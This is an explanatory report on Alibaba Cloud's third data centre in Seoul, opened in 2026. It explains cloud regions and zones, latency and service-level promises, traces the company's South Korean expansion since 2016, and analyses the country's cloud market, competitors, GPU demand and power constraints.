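# Alibaba Cloud's third data centre in South Korea

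## Alibaba Cloud and the terms needed to follow the announcement

On 18 August 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of China's Alibaba Group, opened its third data centre in South Korea, according to Yicai's *阿里云韩国第三座数据中心上线* (2026). The site is in Seoul, like the first two, which opened in 2022 and 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Launches Third Data Center in Korea* notes that the company did not give the site's size or processing capacity. With the opening, the company raised the uptime it promises customers in South Korea from 99.95% to 99.99%. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud adds a third data center in South Korea* (2026) reports six new services for AI agents.

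Alibaba Group, best known for online shopping, set up Alibaba Cloud in 2009, and the cloud business entered South Korea in 2016. 한 (2026), in *[현장] 알리바바 클라우드, 韓 제3 데이터센터 가동…풀스택 AI 지원 앞장선다*, ranked it fourth in the world, behind Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, but didn't say whether the ranking was based on revenue, market share or something else. An older ranking by the research firm Gartner put Alibaba Group third worldwide and first in Asia-Pacific by 2020 revenue from rented infrastructure. Alibaba Cloud (2022) cited that result when it opened its first Seoul site. The two rankings may well be based on different measures, so they don't prove that the company has fallen a place.

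### What a public cloud provider sells

A cloud provider runs large numbers of computers and rents out their use over a network. Most of the industry's vocabulary goes back to *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute. It describes customers taking what they need from a shared pool of machines, without having to ask anyone at the provider, and giving it back when they have finished. Customers typically pay by use. A public cloud is open to anyone, and many customers share the same hardware, so two rival shops in Seoul could be running on one physical server without knowing it.

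The basic product is computing, where the customer rents a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that behaves like a whole computer. Storage holds the customer's files. Network services connect the rented machines to each other and to the internet. With a database service, the provider installs and maintains the database software and the customer supplies the data, such as orders or accounts. Mell and Grance sorted such products by how much of the work the provider takes over. A customer who rents infrastructure still looks after the operating system and the software that runs on it. A customer who rents a platform brings only a program, and a customer who rents software uses a finished application.

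Providers now also sell access to AI models. The customer's program sends a request, such as a contract to summarise, and the provider runs the model on its own chips, returns the answer and charges for the amount of work. Alibaba Cloud's service for this is Model Studio, which it made available locally in Japan along with its fifth Tokyo data centre. A program in Seoul can use a model that runs in another country, so a data centre in Seoul does not guarantee that any particular model runs there. Alibaba Cloud warns customers in its documentation that not every product is available in every location.

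People can also use a model by downloading its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it produces. They can then run the model on their own machines without paying the developer for each call. Alibaba has published the weights of many models in its Qwen family. 한 reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 models that other developers have built from them. Downloading Qwen doesn't make someone an Alibaba Cloud customer, since they can run it on AWS or on their own office computers. But most companies would have to rent machines to run the largest models. Qwen 3.8 Max, which Alibaba released openly in 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At one byte each, the weights alone need 2.4 terabytes of memory.

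An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out a task in several steps, using other programs. An agent handling a refund might look up the order, check the shop's rules, issue the payment and write to the buyer. Each step can involve calls to both the model and a database or other system, so a cloud provider has more to sell to a company that runs agents than to one that only wants a chatbot.

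### Data centres, zones and regions

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses servers with their power, cooling and network links. A region is a provider's group of linked data centres in one metropolitan area, and customers choose a region to decide where their systems will run. An availability zone, or zone, is one or more data centres within a region whose power and network are separate from those of the other zones, so that one zone can fail without the rest. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* states that a customer picks a region and a zone when creating a machine and cannot change either afterwards. A South Korean company that had set up its servers in Alibaba's Tokyo region before 2022 therefore had to create new ones and copy its data across if it wanted to move to Seoul.

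From 2022 Alibaba Cloud's Seoul region had one data centre, and the company still listed a single zone there in 2024. At that stage the terms data centre, zone and region all referred to the same place, and a power failure there could stop the whole region. Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced the second site for the end of June 2025. Customers could then run a system in Zone A, keep a copy in Zone B and move the work to B if A went down, which engineers call failover. A third site means that two are still available when one fails.

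The company's counts indicate that the third data centre is also a third zone. In July 2026 its list of public cloud locations held 32 regions and 105 zones, but it marked two of the regions, with one zone each, as closing down. Without them the list comes to 30 regions and 103 zones, including two zones in Seoul. At the August launch the company gave its total as 30 regions and 104 zones. The increase of one zone, with no new region, matches the addition of a third zone in Seoul.

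AWS also builds every region with at least three zones. But AWS defines a zone as a group of data centres, while Alibaba Cloud has so far had one data centre per zone in Seoul. Two regions with the same number of zones can therefore have very different numbers of buildings.

### Why customers want a region nearby

The first effect of distance is delay, because a program that queries a database has to wait for the signal to travel there and back. Microsoft measured a median round trip of 29 to 30 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) between its Seoul and Tokyo regions for the 30 days to 29 June 2025. For delay inside Seoul, a 2026 Commonware software package for simulating networks includes a table of median figures for AWS regions. Commonware doesn't explain how it got these figures, but they are so close to Microsoft's that they are almost certainly round trips too.

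| Path | Microsoft, regions of its own cloud | Commonware, AWS regions |
|---|---|---|
| Within the Seoul region | no figure | 4 ms |
| Seoul to Busan | 8–9 ms | no figure |
| Seoul to Osaka | 18–20 ms | 25 ms |
| Seoul to Tokyo | 29–30 ms | 36 ms |
| Seoul to California | 130 ms | 134 ms |

These are competitors' networks, and Alibaba Cloud's own could be a few milliseconds faster or slower. It can't be much faster, because Seoul and Tokyo are about 1,150 kilometres apart, based on city coordinates in a DEV Community post, and light in glass fibre covers roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. Even a perfectly straight cable would need nearly 12 milliseconds for the round trip, and real cables take detours. Microsoft's other South Korean region is in Busan, according to Netify's *Microsoft Azure*, and the measured times from Seoul to Busan and from Busan to Tokyo add up almost exactly to the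 time from Seoul to Tokyo. The traffic probably runs down the peninsula and then under the sea.

How much a 30-millisecond delay matters depends on how often a system has to wait for it. If a shop runs its program in Seoul but keeps its database in Tokyo, a page that needs 100 database queries, one after another, spends 3 seconds on them. With the database in Seoul, at 4 milliseconds a query, they take 0.4 seconds. If the program and database are both in Tokyo, loading the page takes only a few round trips between the two cities, and a shopper in Seoul is unlikely to notice the delay. Most AI services are also little affected, because 30 milliseconds adds less than one per cent to the time of a model that needs five seconds to write its answer. Delay alone is therefore a rather weak reason to run AI models in Seoul, though it matters much more for games, payments, or a company whose other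 systems are already in the city.

Even the distance between two zones is too great for some software. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's forum for cloud customers, cites AWS documentation for a delay of 1 to 2 milliseconds between zones in one region. AWS re:Post's *Inter-AZ Latency for SAP* reports that SAP, whose programs run the accounts and warehouses of many large companies, rates a round trip between its application and its database as good up to 0.3 milliseconds and below average beyond 0.7. Alibaba Cloud likewise advises putting machines in the same zone for low delay and in different zones for disaster recovery. A company that wants both will usually keep the application and its database together in one zone and a second copy of both in another.

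Customers also care about which country their data is in. Mell and Grance pointed out that cloud customers generally don't know exactly where their data is, though they may be able to specify a country, a state or a data centre. They do this by choosing a region. Yoon Yongjun, who heads Alibaba Cloud in South Korea, promised at the launch that data stored in the Seoul region would not go abroad without the customer's consent. Where the data is stored does not settle which governments can demand it.

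Recovery after a failure used to conflict with this. When Alibaba Cloud had only one site in Seoul, customers who wanted a second copy of their data with the same provider had to keep it in a region outside South Korea. Distance also slows the safest kind of copying most, because the system waits for the second site to confirm each change before making the next. With Tokyo as the second site, that wait is about 30 milliseconds per change. The second Seoul site removed the conflict in 2025, at least for failures that affect one building but not the rest of the city.

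Alibaba Cloud now promises 99.99% availability in its service level agreement, or SLA. In an SLA, the provider promises to keep a service running for a stated share of the time and owes the customer credits if it falls short. The percentage is a commitment, not a record of how the service has performed. The credits usually come off the cloud bill, so a shop that loses a day's sales to an outage pays less for its servers but isn't compensated for the lost sales.

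### Why "a new data centre" says little about size

The industry measures data centres in megawatts because electricity supply limits how many servers a site can run. A provider can open a data centre by leasing a hall of a few megawatts in somebody else's building or by building a campus that draws hundreds. The Edge Singapore reported in 2025 that AWS and the South Korean carrier SK Telecom jointly planned a 103-megawatt AI site in the southern city of Ulsan. The Ulsan site and a leased 3-megawatt hall would each count as one data centre, although the Ulsan site would have about 34 times the power.

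Alibaba Cloud has disclosed little about its data centres in Seoul. It gave no capacity for the third site, as w.media's *Alibaba Cloud expands South Korean footprint with third data center* (2026) also found. In 2022 it did not identify the facility that housed the first, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Alibaba opens South Korean data center in Seoul*. Either site could be a rented hall or something much larger.

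The company does publish its number of zones, which at least shows the pace of building. The total rose from 82 in March 2022 to 91 in September 2025, when Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced plans for more data centres in several countries, including South Korea. Eleven months later it was 104, a larger increase than in the previous three and a half years. Most zones are still in China, which had 63 of the 103 on the July 2026 list, counting Hong Kong and leaving out the two regions due to close. Beijing had 12 and Tokyo had 5. Seoul has gone from 2 to 3, which makes it one of the larger regions outside China by number of zones, though its rank by megawatts is unknown.

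## 2016 to 2025: market entry and the first two Seoul data centres

Alibaba Cloud sold its services in South Korea for almost six years before it had a data centre there. It could do so because many of its early customers wanted to sell in China, so a server in China was more useful to them than one in Seoul.

### 2016: a Korean shopfront for data centres abroad

Its first big local partner was SK Holdings C&C, the IT services company of the conglomerate SK Group. Alibaba Cloud (2016) announced the agreement on 27 April that year. SK was to build a Korean-language portal that combined the two companies' cloud services under a single account, and to monitor customers' systems around the clock. The partners named gaming, online shopping and IT companies as their target customers. SK's head of cloud business called the deal "a fast track to China" for these customers. Both companies also hoped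 to serve Chinese firms operating in South Korea.

SK C&C opened the service about four months later. It gave customers access to nine data centres, seven in Greater China and two in the United States, as Lee (2016) reported in *SK C&C opens Alibaba Cloud service for Korean users*. None was in South Korea. Alibaba hadn't set up a Korean branch for the business either, and relied on two partners, SK C&C and Bankware Global. SK C&C offered technical support to small and medium-sized companies and predicted high demand because it expected the Chinese market to grow.

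Bankware Global, which writes software for banks and insurers, sold Alibaba's cloud under the brand CLOUDLINK. Alibaba Cloud's *CLOUDLINK (Bankware Global)* describes services that included billing in won, a Korean-language support line, a dedicated network line between South Korea and China, management of Chinese web addresses, help with the registration China requires for websites hosted on the mainland, and a connection to the payment service Alipay. These services suggest that the early customers were South Korean businesses selling to China. A Seoul cosmetics shop opening a Chinese website would have needed nearly all of them, while a shop selling only within South Korea would have needed just the won billing and the support line, and its pages would have had to be served from abroad.

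SK C&C could probably serve that second kind of customer without Alibaba. In August 2016 it was also IBM's partner for a data centre in South Korea, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM follows Amazon and Microsoft to South Korea* (2016), and Amazon had opened in Seoul at the start of that year. Alibaba Cloud did not name SK C&C among its partners in its 2021, 2022 and 2025 announcements. The cloud reseller Megazone, also a partner since 2016, is the most prominent partner in all three. The SK arrangement may well have lapsed, though SK C&C's omission from the announcements is weak evidence of this.

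Alibaba Cloud dates its entry into the South Korean market to 2016, when it began selling there through partners. Some accounts give a later date. Ding and Lee (2025) wrote in *Alibaba Cloud to start second data centre in South Korea by June* that it entered in 2022 with a data centre in Seoul.

### October 2021 to March 2022: the first site

Alibaba Cloud announced plans for data centres in South Korea and Thailand on 20 October 2021 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba's cloud computing event. In *Alibaba Cloud to Launch New Data Centers and Innovate Products* (2021), Alibaba Group promised that South Korean businesses of all sizes could run their most important systems with less delay. In Seoul the next day, Alibaba Cloud (2021) said the South Korean data centre would open in the first half of 2022, citing rising demand from local clients. Stone Ni, then its head in South Korea, added that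 clients would no longer have to worry about compliance and data sovereignty, meaning which country's laws govern their data.

The customer that the company chose as its example had little use for servers in Seoul, despite these reasons to want them. Amorepacific China, the Chinese business of the South Korean cosmetics company, used Alibaba's software to analyse sales and stock and to aim advertising at Chinese shoppers. This was the kind of business that the 2016 partnerships were meant to attract, but it provides little evidence about demand for computing inside South Korea.

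Alibaba Cloud also sought much smaller customers. In September 2021, a month before it announced the site, it offered start-ups up to $20,000 each in credits for its services (Alibaba Cloud, 2021). To qualify, a company had to be unlisted, have no more than $500,000 in annual revenue and have already raised seed funding, a start-up's first money from outside investors. Small games companies could get six months of free service and regular meetings with Alibaba's engineers. Both offers included help expanding across Asia.

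The company named two small customers at the time. Sebang Chain, an accessories exporter with operations in South Korea, China and Vietnam, had used Alibaba's network to make its connections between countries faster and more stable. Huarendejia, which Alibaba Cloud described as the largest online Chinese supermarket in South Korea, rented virtual machines and used a text-message service to expand into China and other markets. A Seoul site could have helped Huarendejia because it had shoppers in South Korea, but the links between countries mattered more for Sebang Chain.

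The data centre opened on 30 March 2022. Alibaba Cloud attributed the opening to its South Korean customers' "strong needs for digital transformation". The industry uses this term for moving a company's work, such as sales, stock-keeping and accounts, into software, and it covers nearly everything a cloud provider sells. The centre offered computing, networks, storage, security, databases and AI, along with packages for particular industries. South Korean companies could already rent most of these from Alibaba in other countries, so the site mainly added a location in South Korea.

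To fill its first Seoul data centre, the company offered $1 million in credits to customers who joined in March and April. That would have covered 50 companies at the start-up programme's maximum of $20,000 each. The company also aimed to train at least 2,000 IT professionals within the fiscal year, because a shortage of skilled staff was holding customers back. When it announced the second site three years later, it didn't report how many it had trained.

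Six days before the opening, Alibaba Cloud (2022) had presented Lala Station, a South Korean company that sells goods through live video. Lala Station had bought a more or less complete set of tools for this business, including low-bandwidth video, capacity for sudden jumps in viewers, on-screen product information and messages, AI-translated subtitles and payment tools. It wanted to reach shoppers in Southeast Asia as well as South Korea.

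Southeast Asia was also the main target in October 2022, when Alibaba Cloud agreed with the Korea Indie Game Association to give independent games companies free training and advice and introduce them to investors. The company said that games developers increasingly wanted reliable cross-border networks, stable computing, security and real-time data analysis. A separate agreement with the Next Challenge Foundation, which supports start-ups, also had overseas expansion as a goal. China was still part of the pitch at the Seoul site's opening in March, when the head of Megazone's subsidiary MegazoneSoft presented the site as an opportunity for companies that wanted to enter global markets, "including China".

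### One site in Seoul, a second copy in Japan

At that time, Alibaba Cloud listed three zones in Tokyo but only one, Zone A, in Seoul. Customers in Seoul therefore couldn't follow the company's advice to spread machines over several zones to protect against disasters.

Customers who wanted a second site had to copy their data to neighbouring countries such as Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Cloud to Launch Second Korean Data Center This Month*. This somewhat undercut Ni's 2021 promise. Customers who wanted a backup without sending data abroad needed a rival provider or their own server room, which meant running two different systems.

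This mattered less to a games company with players in Seoul, Singapore and Jakarta, which would have had servers in several countries anyway. An online shop with South Korean buyers had more reason for concern, because its backup would contain their names, addresses and orders. AWS and Microsoft, which each had at least three zones in Seoul by then, could offer such a shop a second copy of its data in the same city. Alibaba Cloud's offer was therefore weaker for the domestic customers that a local data centre was supposed to attract.

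Like Seoul, Manila, Bangkok and Dubai each had a single zone on the same list. By March 2026 Alibaba Cloud listed two zones in all four cities, and the only region outside China with a single zone was a newer one in Mexico. The company seems to have opened regions with one site and added a second later, regardless of the local market. The second Seoul site therefore looks partly like routine construction, which the company would probably have built eventually even without a surge in South Korean demand.

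### June 2025: the second site

Alibaba Cloud announced its second Seoul data centre more than three years after its first. It made the announcement at a press briefing in Seoul on 19 June 2025 and planned to start running the data centre by the end of that month.

The long gap fits a slow period across the company. Alibaba Cloud had 85 zones worldwide in October 2022, and Ding and Lee put the number at 87 in June 2025. The Sydney and Mumbai regions, with two zones each, were on the older list and had gone by March 2026. Even if both closed between the two counts, the company opened only about six zones in more than two and a half years. An Alibaba spokesperson told Ding and Lee that the second Seoul site was part of the group's 2025 plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure, which made more money available for building in South Korea and elsewhere.

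Alibaba Cloud gave a different reason in its announcement, citing local businesses' growing demand for cloud computing and AI. It also said the launch answered "anticipated" demand for AI infrastructure as more companies adopted generative AI, so at least some of the demand was a forecast.

The added services were less closely tied to AI than the company's explanation for them suggested. The company promised a wider choice of databases, tools for analysing very large amounts of data, and cloud-native products, which help customers build software from small parts that can run on many rented machines at once. It said these would support customers' AI applications, and they probably do, since AI agents rely on databases. But the company did not announce any AI chips or models for the site, or disclose the site's size or processing capacity.

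The clearest gain was in backup, since a customer could now keep both copies of a system in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily said this made a multi-cloud strategy possible, which is confusing because multi-cloud usually means using more than one provider. Two Alibaba sites protect a customer if one building loses power, but they don't help much if the fault is in software that both sites share or if the customer has a dispute with Alibaba.

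To benefit from Zone B, a company with one server in Zone A had to pay for a second server in Zone B, keep the data on the two in sync, and arrange for the work to move across after a failure. Alibaba Cloud's country head, Yoon Yongjun, acknowledged in remarks that w.media reported in 2026 that even then, if one site failed, the other site had to carry the whole load.

Yoon also promised special price promotions. Reporters at the briefing were more interested in security and asked whether data could end up in China. In response, the company cited its K-ISMS security certification of December 2023. Reporters also asked whether it would seek the CSAP certification needed to sell to public bodies, but Yoon had no firm plans to do so.

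### The customers of 2025

Univa, a South Korean AI company, built an AI agent product on Qwen, which it said it chose for its command of Korean. In Alibaba Cloud's announcement, Univa's chief executive, Nam MyungJin, credited Alibaba's technology with cutting costs by more than 30% and raising the accuracy of Korean language processing from 45% to 95%.

Taken literally, the second figure means that errors fell from 55 in every 100 answers to 5. But it comes from a customer quoted in a press release, and neither company described a test. Accuracy could mean understanding a question, extracting a name from a document or giving a correct answer, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. It is also unclear what scored 45%. If it was an old or very small model, almost any good model of 2025 might have produced a similar jump. The saving is hard to interpret too, because Univa didn't say which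 costs fell or what it had been paying for before. The figures are evidence that Univa was a satisfied customer, but not that Qwen handled Korean better than its competitors did.

Even if both figures are right, they have little to do with the new building, because a better model improves Korean answers wherever it runs. Univa used Alibaba's cloud as well as Qwen, but the company didn't say in which region.

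Snow, a subsidiary of the South Korean internet company Naver, used Alibaba's video-generation model, Wan, to restyle users' portraits, either in preset styles or from templates that users uploaded. This was a sale of AI to a well-known South Korean group, but Snow used Wan for its app in China, so the work did not require servers in Seoul.

Lala Station returned as the third case, three years after its first appearance. Its chief executive said the platform now served shoppers across Southeast Asia as well as South Korea, which suggests that the 2022 plan had worked to some extent. He gave no figures for viewers or sales. Still, a customer that stays for three years and expands is in some ways better evidence than Univa's percentages, because it has had time to switch providers.

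### From digitalisation to AI

Alibaba Cloud's stated reasons for building changed more between the two launches than its business did. The list of services at the first site in 2022 began with computing and networks and ended with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after that site opened, and by June 2025 AI had become the main reason the company gave for building. It still mentioned digital transformation in the announcement, but to describe what it had been doing for customers since 2016.

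The kind of customer it presented changed much less. Of the six companies that Alibaba Cloud used as examples between 2021 and 2025, five were doing business in China, Southeast Asia or both with its help. Only Univa's case rested on the South Korean market alone. Companies chosen for press releases are not a fair sample, and Alibaba Cloud may have had many domestic customers that it never mentioned. In neither 2022 nor 2025 did it publish customer numbers, South Korean revenue or a figure for how full the first site was, so readers cannot tell from its statements about demand whether that site was full or half empty.

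Some of Alibaba Cloud's new business was outside AI. Five days after announcing the second site, the company took on Uniplus, a technology start-up in Incheon, as a reseller to other start-ups in the area (Alibaba Cloud, 2025). Uniplus wanted to sell blockchain software abroad through Alibaba's network.

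## 2025 to 2026: South Korean demand for AI computing and the companies competing for it

At the August 2026 launch, Yoon Yongjun described South Korea as a market with very high demand for digital infrastructure and AI, as 한 reported. He was right, but how much of that demand reaches Alibaba Cloud is much harder to tell, because the growth appears in other companies' accounts. A good part of the demand is also for large clusters of AI chips. 한's list of services at the third site includes computing, storage, databases and security, but no such clusters.

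### Growth in cloud spending

South Korea's cloud companies had revenue of 9.26 trillion won in 2024, 25.2% more than in 2023, according to the science ministry's annual survey, as DigitalToday reported in March 2026. That is about $6.2 billion at 1,505 won to the dollar, the rate implied by a conversion in Park (2026), *South Korea's digital platform sales top 161 trillion won*. Revenue had been growing by an average of 23.2% a year since 2020. Rented infrastructure, Alibaba Cloud's main business, brought in 3.94 trillion won, up 24.4%. Revenue grew fastest, by 31.4%, at firms that manage other companies' cloud systems.

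The research firm IDC estimated a smaller market for the same year, 6.24 trillion won, partly because it doesn't count those management firms, as the ministry does. IDC expected the market to grow 18.9% in 2025 and an average of 18.6% a year through 2029, when it would reach 14.6 trillion won. That is slower than in 2024 but would still more than double the market in five years. Five days before Alibaba's launch, *'클라우드에서 AI로' SW 생태계 중심축 이동* (최, 2026) reported on another official survey, which likewise indicated that cloud services were maturing and that AI was replacing them as the software industry's source of growth.

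Company accounts are more recent, and the figures below are for the third quarter of 2026. Those for Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, come from 박 (2026), *삼성SDS, IT서비스 매출 절반이 '클라우드'···저마진 SI 줄이고 AX로*. The rest come from 한 (2026), *韓 클라우드 3사, AI 열풍에 활짝…데이터센터 확장 가속*.

| Business | Revenue, billion won | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS, cloud | 796.1 | +18% |
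| KT Cloud | 268.2 | +7.7% |
| Naver, services for businesses | 193.3 | +33.0% |
| NHN, technology division | 171.7 | +53.6% |

Together, these businesses grew by about 21%, close to the market's usual pace. The total is only a rough guide, because Naver's figure includes a project in Saudi Arabia and Samsung SDS must define cloud much more broadly than IDC does. Samsung SDS's revenue for this one quarter is larger than the 703 billion won that IDC credited it with for all of 2024. Still, the accounts show very uneven growth, most of it at companies that rent out AI chips, rather than an AI-driven surge across all South Korean cloud spending.

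### The rush for GPUs

Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. NHN Cloud has invested in them more heavily than its South Korean rivals. Its revenue rose 75.5% in a year, and 한 reported that NHN Cloud had sold all the GPU capacity open to outside customers at its Factory X Seoul site for the next five years. The site holds 7,656 of Nvidia's B200 chips. These five-year commitments are better evidence of demand than anything in Alibaba Cloud's announcements, because the customers have to pay even if their AI projects fail.

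However, a good deal of this demand comes from the state. Factory X Seoul is part of a government programme to expand AI computing, and KT Cloud attributed some of its growth to a state-supported computing project and to public bodies moving to the cloud. NHN Cloud does have a large private customer, the games company Krafton, for which it builds and runs a GPU cluster.

Some of the demand comes from outside South Korea. Naver Cloud signed a contract to supply computing to an American company that runs AI models for others. The contract is worth about 2 trillion won, roughly ten times what Naver's services for businesses earned in the quarter. Naver plans to start with 55 megawatts of capacity in 2027 and reach 200 by 2028, working with Nvidia and the asset manager Brookfield. If American AI companies are willing to buy capacity from a South Korean provider, construction in the country is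 a poor measure of what local firms need.

KT has the largest plans of the three companies that 한 covered. It runs 152 megawatts of data centres and wants to add 1,000 megawatts by 2031, investing about 5 trillion won over five years. It has identified 20 main sites with room for 911 megawatts, but has made a final investment decision on only 200 megawatts and expects to decide on another 60 by the end of 2026. KT says it will build according to actual demand and lease 80% of the new capacity.

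### What ordinary companies use

Most firms need far less computing power than a GPU cluster provides. An official survey from 2023 found that 69.5% of companies with ten or more employees used cloud computing, and 80.9% of those used it for email, according to Asia Business Daily's *3 out of 10 Companies Use AI... 70% Use Cloud Services*. Such a survey counts a company with hosted email as a cloud user even if it has never rented a server.

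In the same survey, 28% of companies reported using AI, up from 2.5% in the 2020 edition. So fast a rise looks more like a change in what people count as AI than a change in what companies do. Of the companies that used AI, 69.4% used it for image recognition, while only 30.4% used it to write documents and gather information. Some image recognition, such as a factory camera that spots scratched parts, probably runs on a computer beside the production line rather than in the cloud. The government's Survey of Business Activities, which covers a different set of companies, found only 6.4% using AI in 2023. Both figures predate the AI agents that Alibaba Cloud now wants to sell, and use has surely risen since. Still, they suggest that no single adoption rate is a reliable measure of demand for cloud AI.

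Financial firms are a more promising group. A joint study by AWS and IDC found that 92% of the country's financial institutions had adopted public cloud services, according to Asia Business Daily's *92% of Korean Financial Institutions Adopt Cloud; Over Half Choose AWS (Comprehensive)*. AWS had an interest in the result, and the figure doesn't measure how much each institution spends. Most of the institutions using the cloud had adopted it mainly for disaster recovery, which additional sites in Seoul are well suited to, but more than half had already chosen AWS.

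Kwon Eun-tae, a science ministry official, told a conference in September 2026 that cloud adoption in South Korea was still low compared with other major countries (안, 2026, *권은태 과기정통부 과장 "AI 컴퓨팅 자원 지속 확충⋯민간 투자 적극 지원"*). Kwon also thought that public bodies made too little use of cloud services run by private companies. The market therefore has room to grow, but companies that have not yet adopted cloud services presumably have reasons, and another data centre from a fourth or fifth provider may not address them.

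### Who has the market

South Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, collected sales figures from 16 providers for a study in 2022. Amazon's share of the market for rented infrastructure and platforms fell from 77.9% in 2019 to 62.1% in 2021, according to South Korea's summary of the study in the OECD's *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025). DigitalToday reported IDC figures for 2024 that cover infrastructure separately and also give a share of the whole market, including finished software.

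| Provider | Infrastructure and platforms, 2019 | Infrastructure and platforms, 2021 | Infrastructure only, 2024 | Whole market, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 77.9% | 62.1% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| Microsoft | 6.7% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Google | 3.5% | 6.5% | no figure | no figure |
| Naver | 2.8% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Samsung SDS | no figure | no figure | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| KT | no figure | no figure | 6.0% | 2.0% |

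The two sets of figures measure different things. The infrastructure column leaves out platforms and software, which Microsoft sells a lot of, so Microsoft didn't necessarily lose more than half its share after 2021. The evidence for AWS's decline looks stronger, because its share fell by almost 16 percentage points between 2019 and 2021 on a single measure, even though its sales have kept growing (by 24.9% in 2024).

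DigitalToday reported that Samsung SDS had just overtaken Microsoft, while Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Rises to No. 2 in Korea's Cloud Industry* had it in second place since 2023. The companies' growth rates imply that Samsung SDS earned about 543 billion won in 2023 and Microsoft about 467 billion, so Samsung SDS was already ahead. It started with an advantage that Alibaba Cloud can't copy, because it belongs to a group of very large companies that need IT services. But its sales to customers outside the group rose 92% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박, so it is now competing with other cloud providers for the same customers.

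These figures don't include a share for Alibaba Cloud. The five providers with a 2024 infrastructure share add up to 86.6%, which leaves 13.4% for all the others, including Google, NHN Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and its Chinese rival Tencent. Even with all of that 13.4%, Alibaba Cloud would have been behind Samsung SDS, and its real share was probably a few per cent at most. It had one site in Seoul in 2024 and may have gained share since then, but it would have had to grow much faster than the market to become one of the main providers.

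In October 2026, slides by Naver Cloud executive Bae Seong-jun gave 62.1% as the 2021 share of all foreign companies in the infrastructure market, according to 최 (2026), *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*. The regulator gave that figure for Amazon alone. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 80.6%, so Bae understated his own case that foreign providers are strong. He also said that private customers tend to prefer global providers because these fit better with their business abroad. This preference should help Alibaba Cloud with companies that sell in China or Southeast Asia.

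### Three zones, six years later

AWS opened its Seoul region in January 2016 and had four zones there by 2020. Google opened its region with three zones in February 2020 (Broodney and Harshman, 2020, *Here to serve Korea's businesses with a new GCP region in Seoul*), and Microsoft had three by 2022. Alibaba Cloud reached three zones more than six years after Google and at least four years after Microsoft. For customers comparing reliability, the August opening removed a disadvantage but gave Alibaba Cloud no advantage over any of the three American companies.

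Google's experience gives some idea of what such a region can do for a smaller provider. Its share rose from 3.5% in 2019, before it had servers in Seoul, to 6.5% in 2021. But Naver's share rose even more over the same two years and Microsoft's nearly doubled, so much of Google's gain may have come from customers diversifying away from AWS. Google also had an easier start, because on opening day it could name Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, SK Telecom and the games company Netmarble as customers, whereas Alibaba Cloud's examples in 2022 were mostly small exporters.

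Among South Korean providers, Naver has a large data centre in Sejong, south of Seoul, and KT rents out space in its buildings as well as selling cloud services. They can also sell to public bodies, which Alibaba Cloud could not do in 2025 because it lacked the necessary certification. Bae considered the public sector practically the only steady source of demand for South Korean providers. The government wants all public information systems in the cloud by 2030, but according to his slides only 42.4% had moved, and the interior ministry's budget for the work had fallen from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026.

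AWS is building an AI site with SK in Ulsan, well outside the capital. The site is planned at 103 megawatts, about two thirds of the capacity KT runs today.

### Public money and a doubtful dollar figure

The government does a lot to create both demand and supply. It is building a national AI computing centre and helps companies buy or rent GPUs. Kwon described tax relief for AI investment and a single voucher that firms can spend on AI, data and cloud services. A small company may use the voucher to buy computing that it wouldn't have paid for itself. Such purchases count as revenue growth but could stop if the subsidy ends.

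In June 2026 the government announced three much larger projects that include AI data centres. w.media put the expected investment at $644.9 billion through 2035. At 1,505 won to the dollar, this would be about 970 trillion won, or 97 trillion a year over ten years. For comparison, South Korea's entire digital industry, which includes far more than cloud companies, had sales of 1,378 trillion won in 2024, according to 박 (2026), in *국내 디지털산업 연매출 1378조원...연간 9.3% 성장*.

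The outlet previously made a tenfold error in its 2025 article about Alibaba Cloud's second Seoul site, converting a proposed 100 trillion won investment in AI to $735 billion instead of $73.5 billion. If the 2026 figure contains the same error, the correct amount would be $64.5 billion, or about 97 trillion won.

There is some reason to suspect the $644.9 billion figure. The 2026 article also cites a forecast by the research firm Arizton that South Korea's entire data centre market will be worth $16.23 billion in 2031. An investment of $64 billion a year would be about four times that, while $6.4 billion a year would be less than half of it. But Arizton made its forecast in January, before the government's announcement, and the $644.9 billion may cover all three projects, including things that aren't data centres. So the figure could be correct but of little use for estimating how many servers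 South Korea will get. Either way, the plan is for the next decade and can't explain why Alibaba Cloud needed a third site in 2026.

In 2025, Arizton expected the market to grow by about 12% a year to 2030. Its 2026 forecast implies growth of about 21% a year to 2031. Yet its estimate of the market's size barely rose, from $4.99 billion for 2024 to $5.04 billion for 2025. If the two editions are comparable, nearly all the expected acceleration had yet to happen.

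### Power around Seoul

The electricity grid limits how much data centre capacity companies can build around Seoul to meet this demand. Data centres cluster there because customers and network links are nearby, but much of the country's power comes from plants on the coasts, and the transmission lines to Seoul are short of capacity. New lines take many years to build, partly because residents along the route object.

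The government has responded by making large connections harder to get. A rule change in 2023 allowed the state power company, KEPCO, to refuse new customers who want 5 megawatts or more if supplying them would endanger the grid. Under the Special Act on the Promotion of Distributed Energy, in force since June 2024, developers who want 10 megawatts or more in strained areas such as greater Seoul must also submit an assessment of their effect on the grid.

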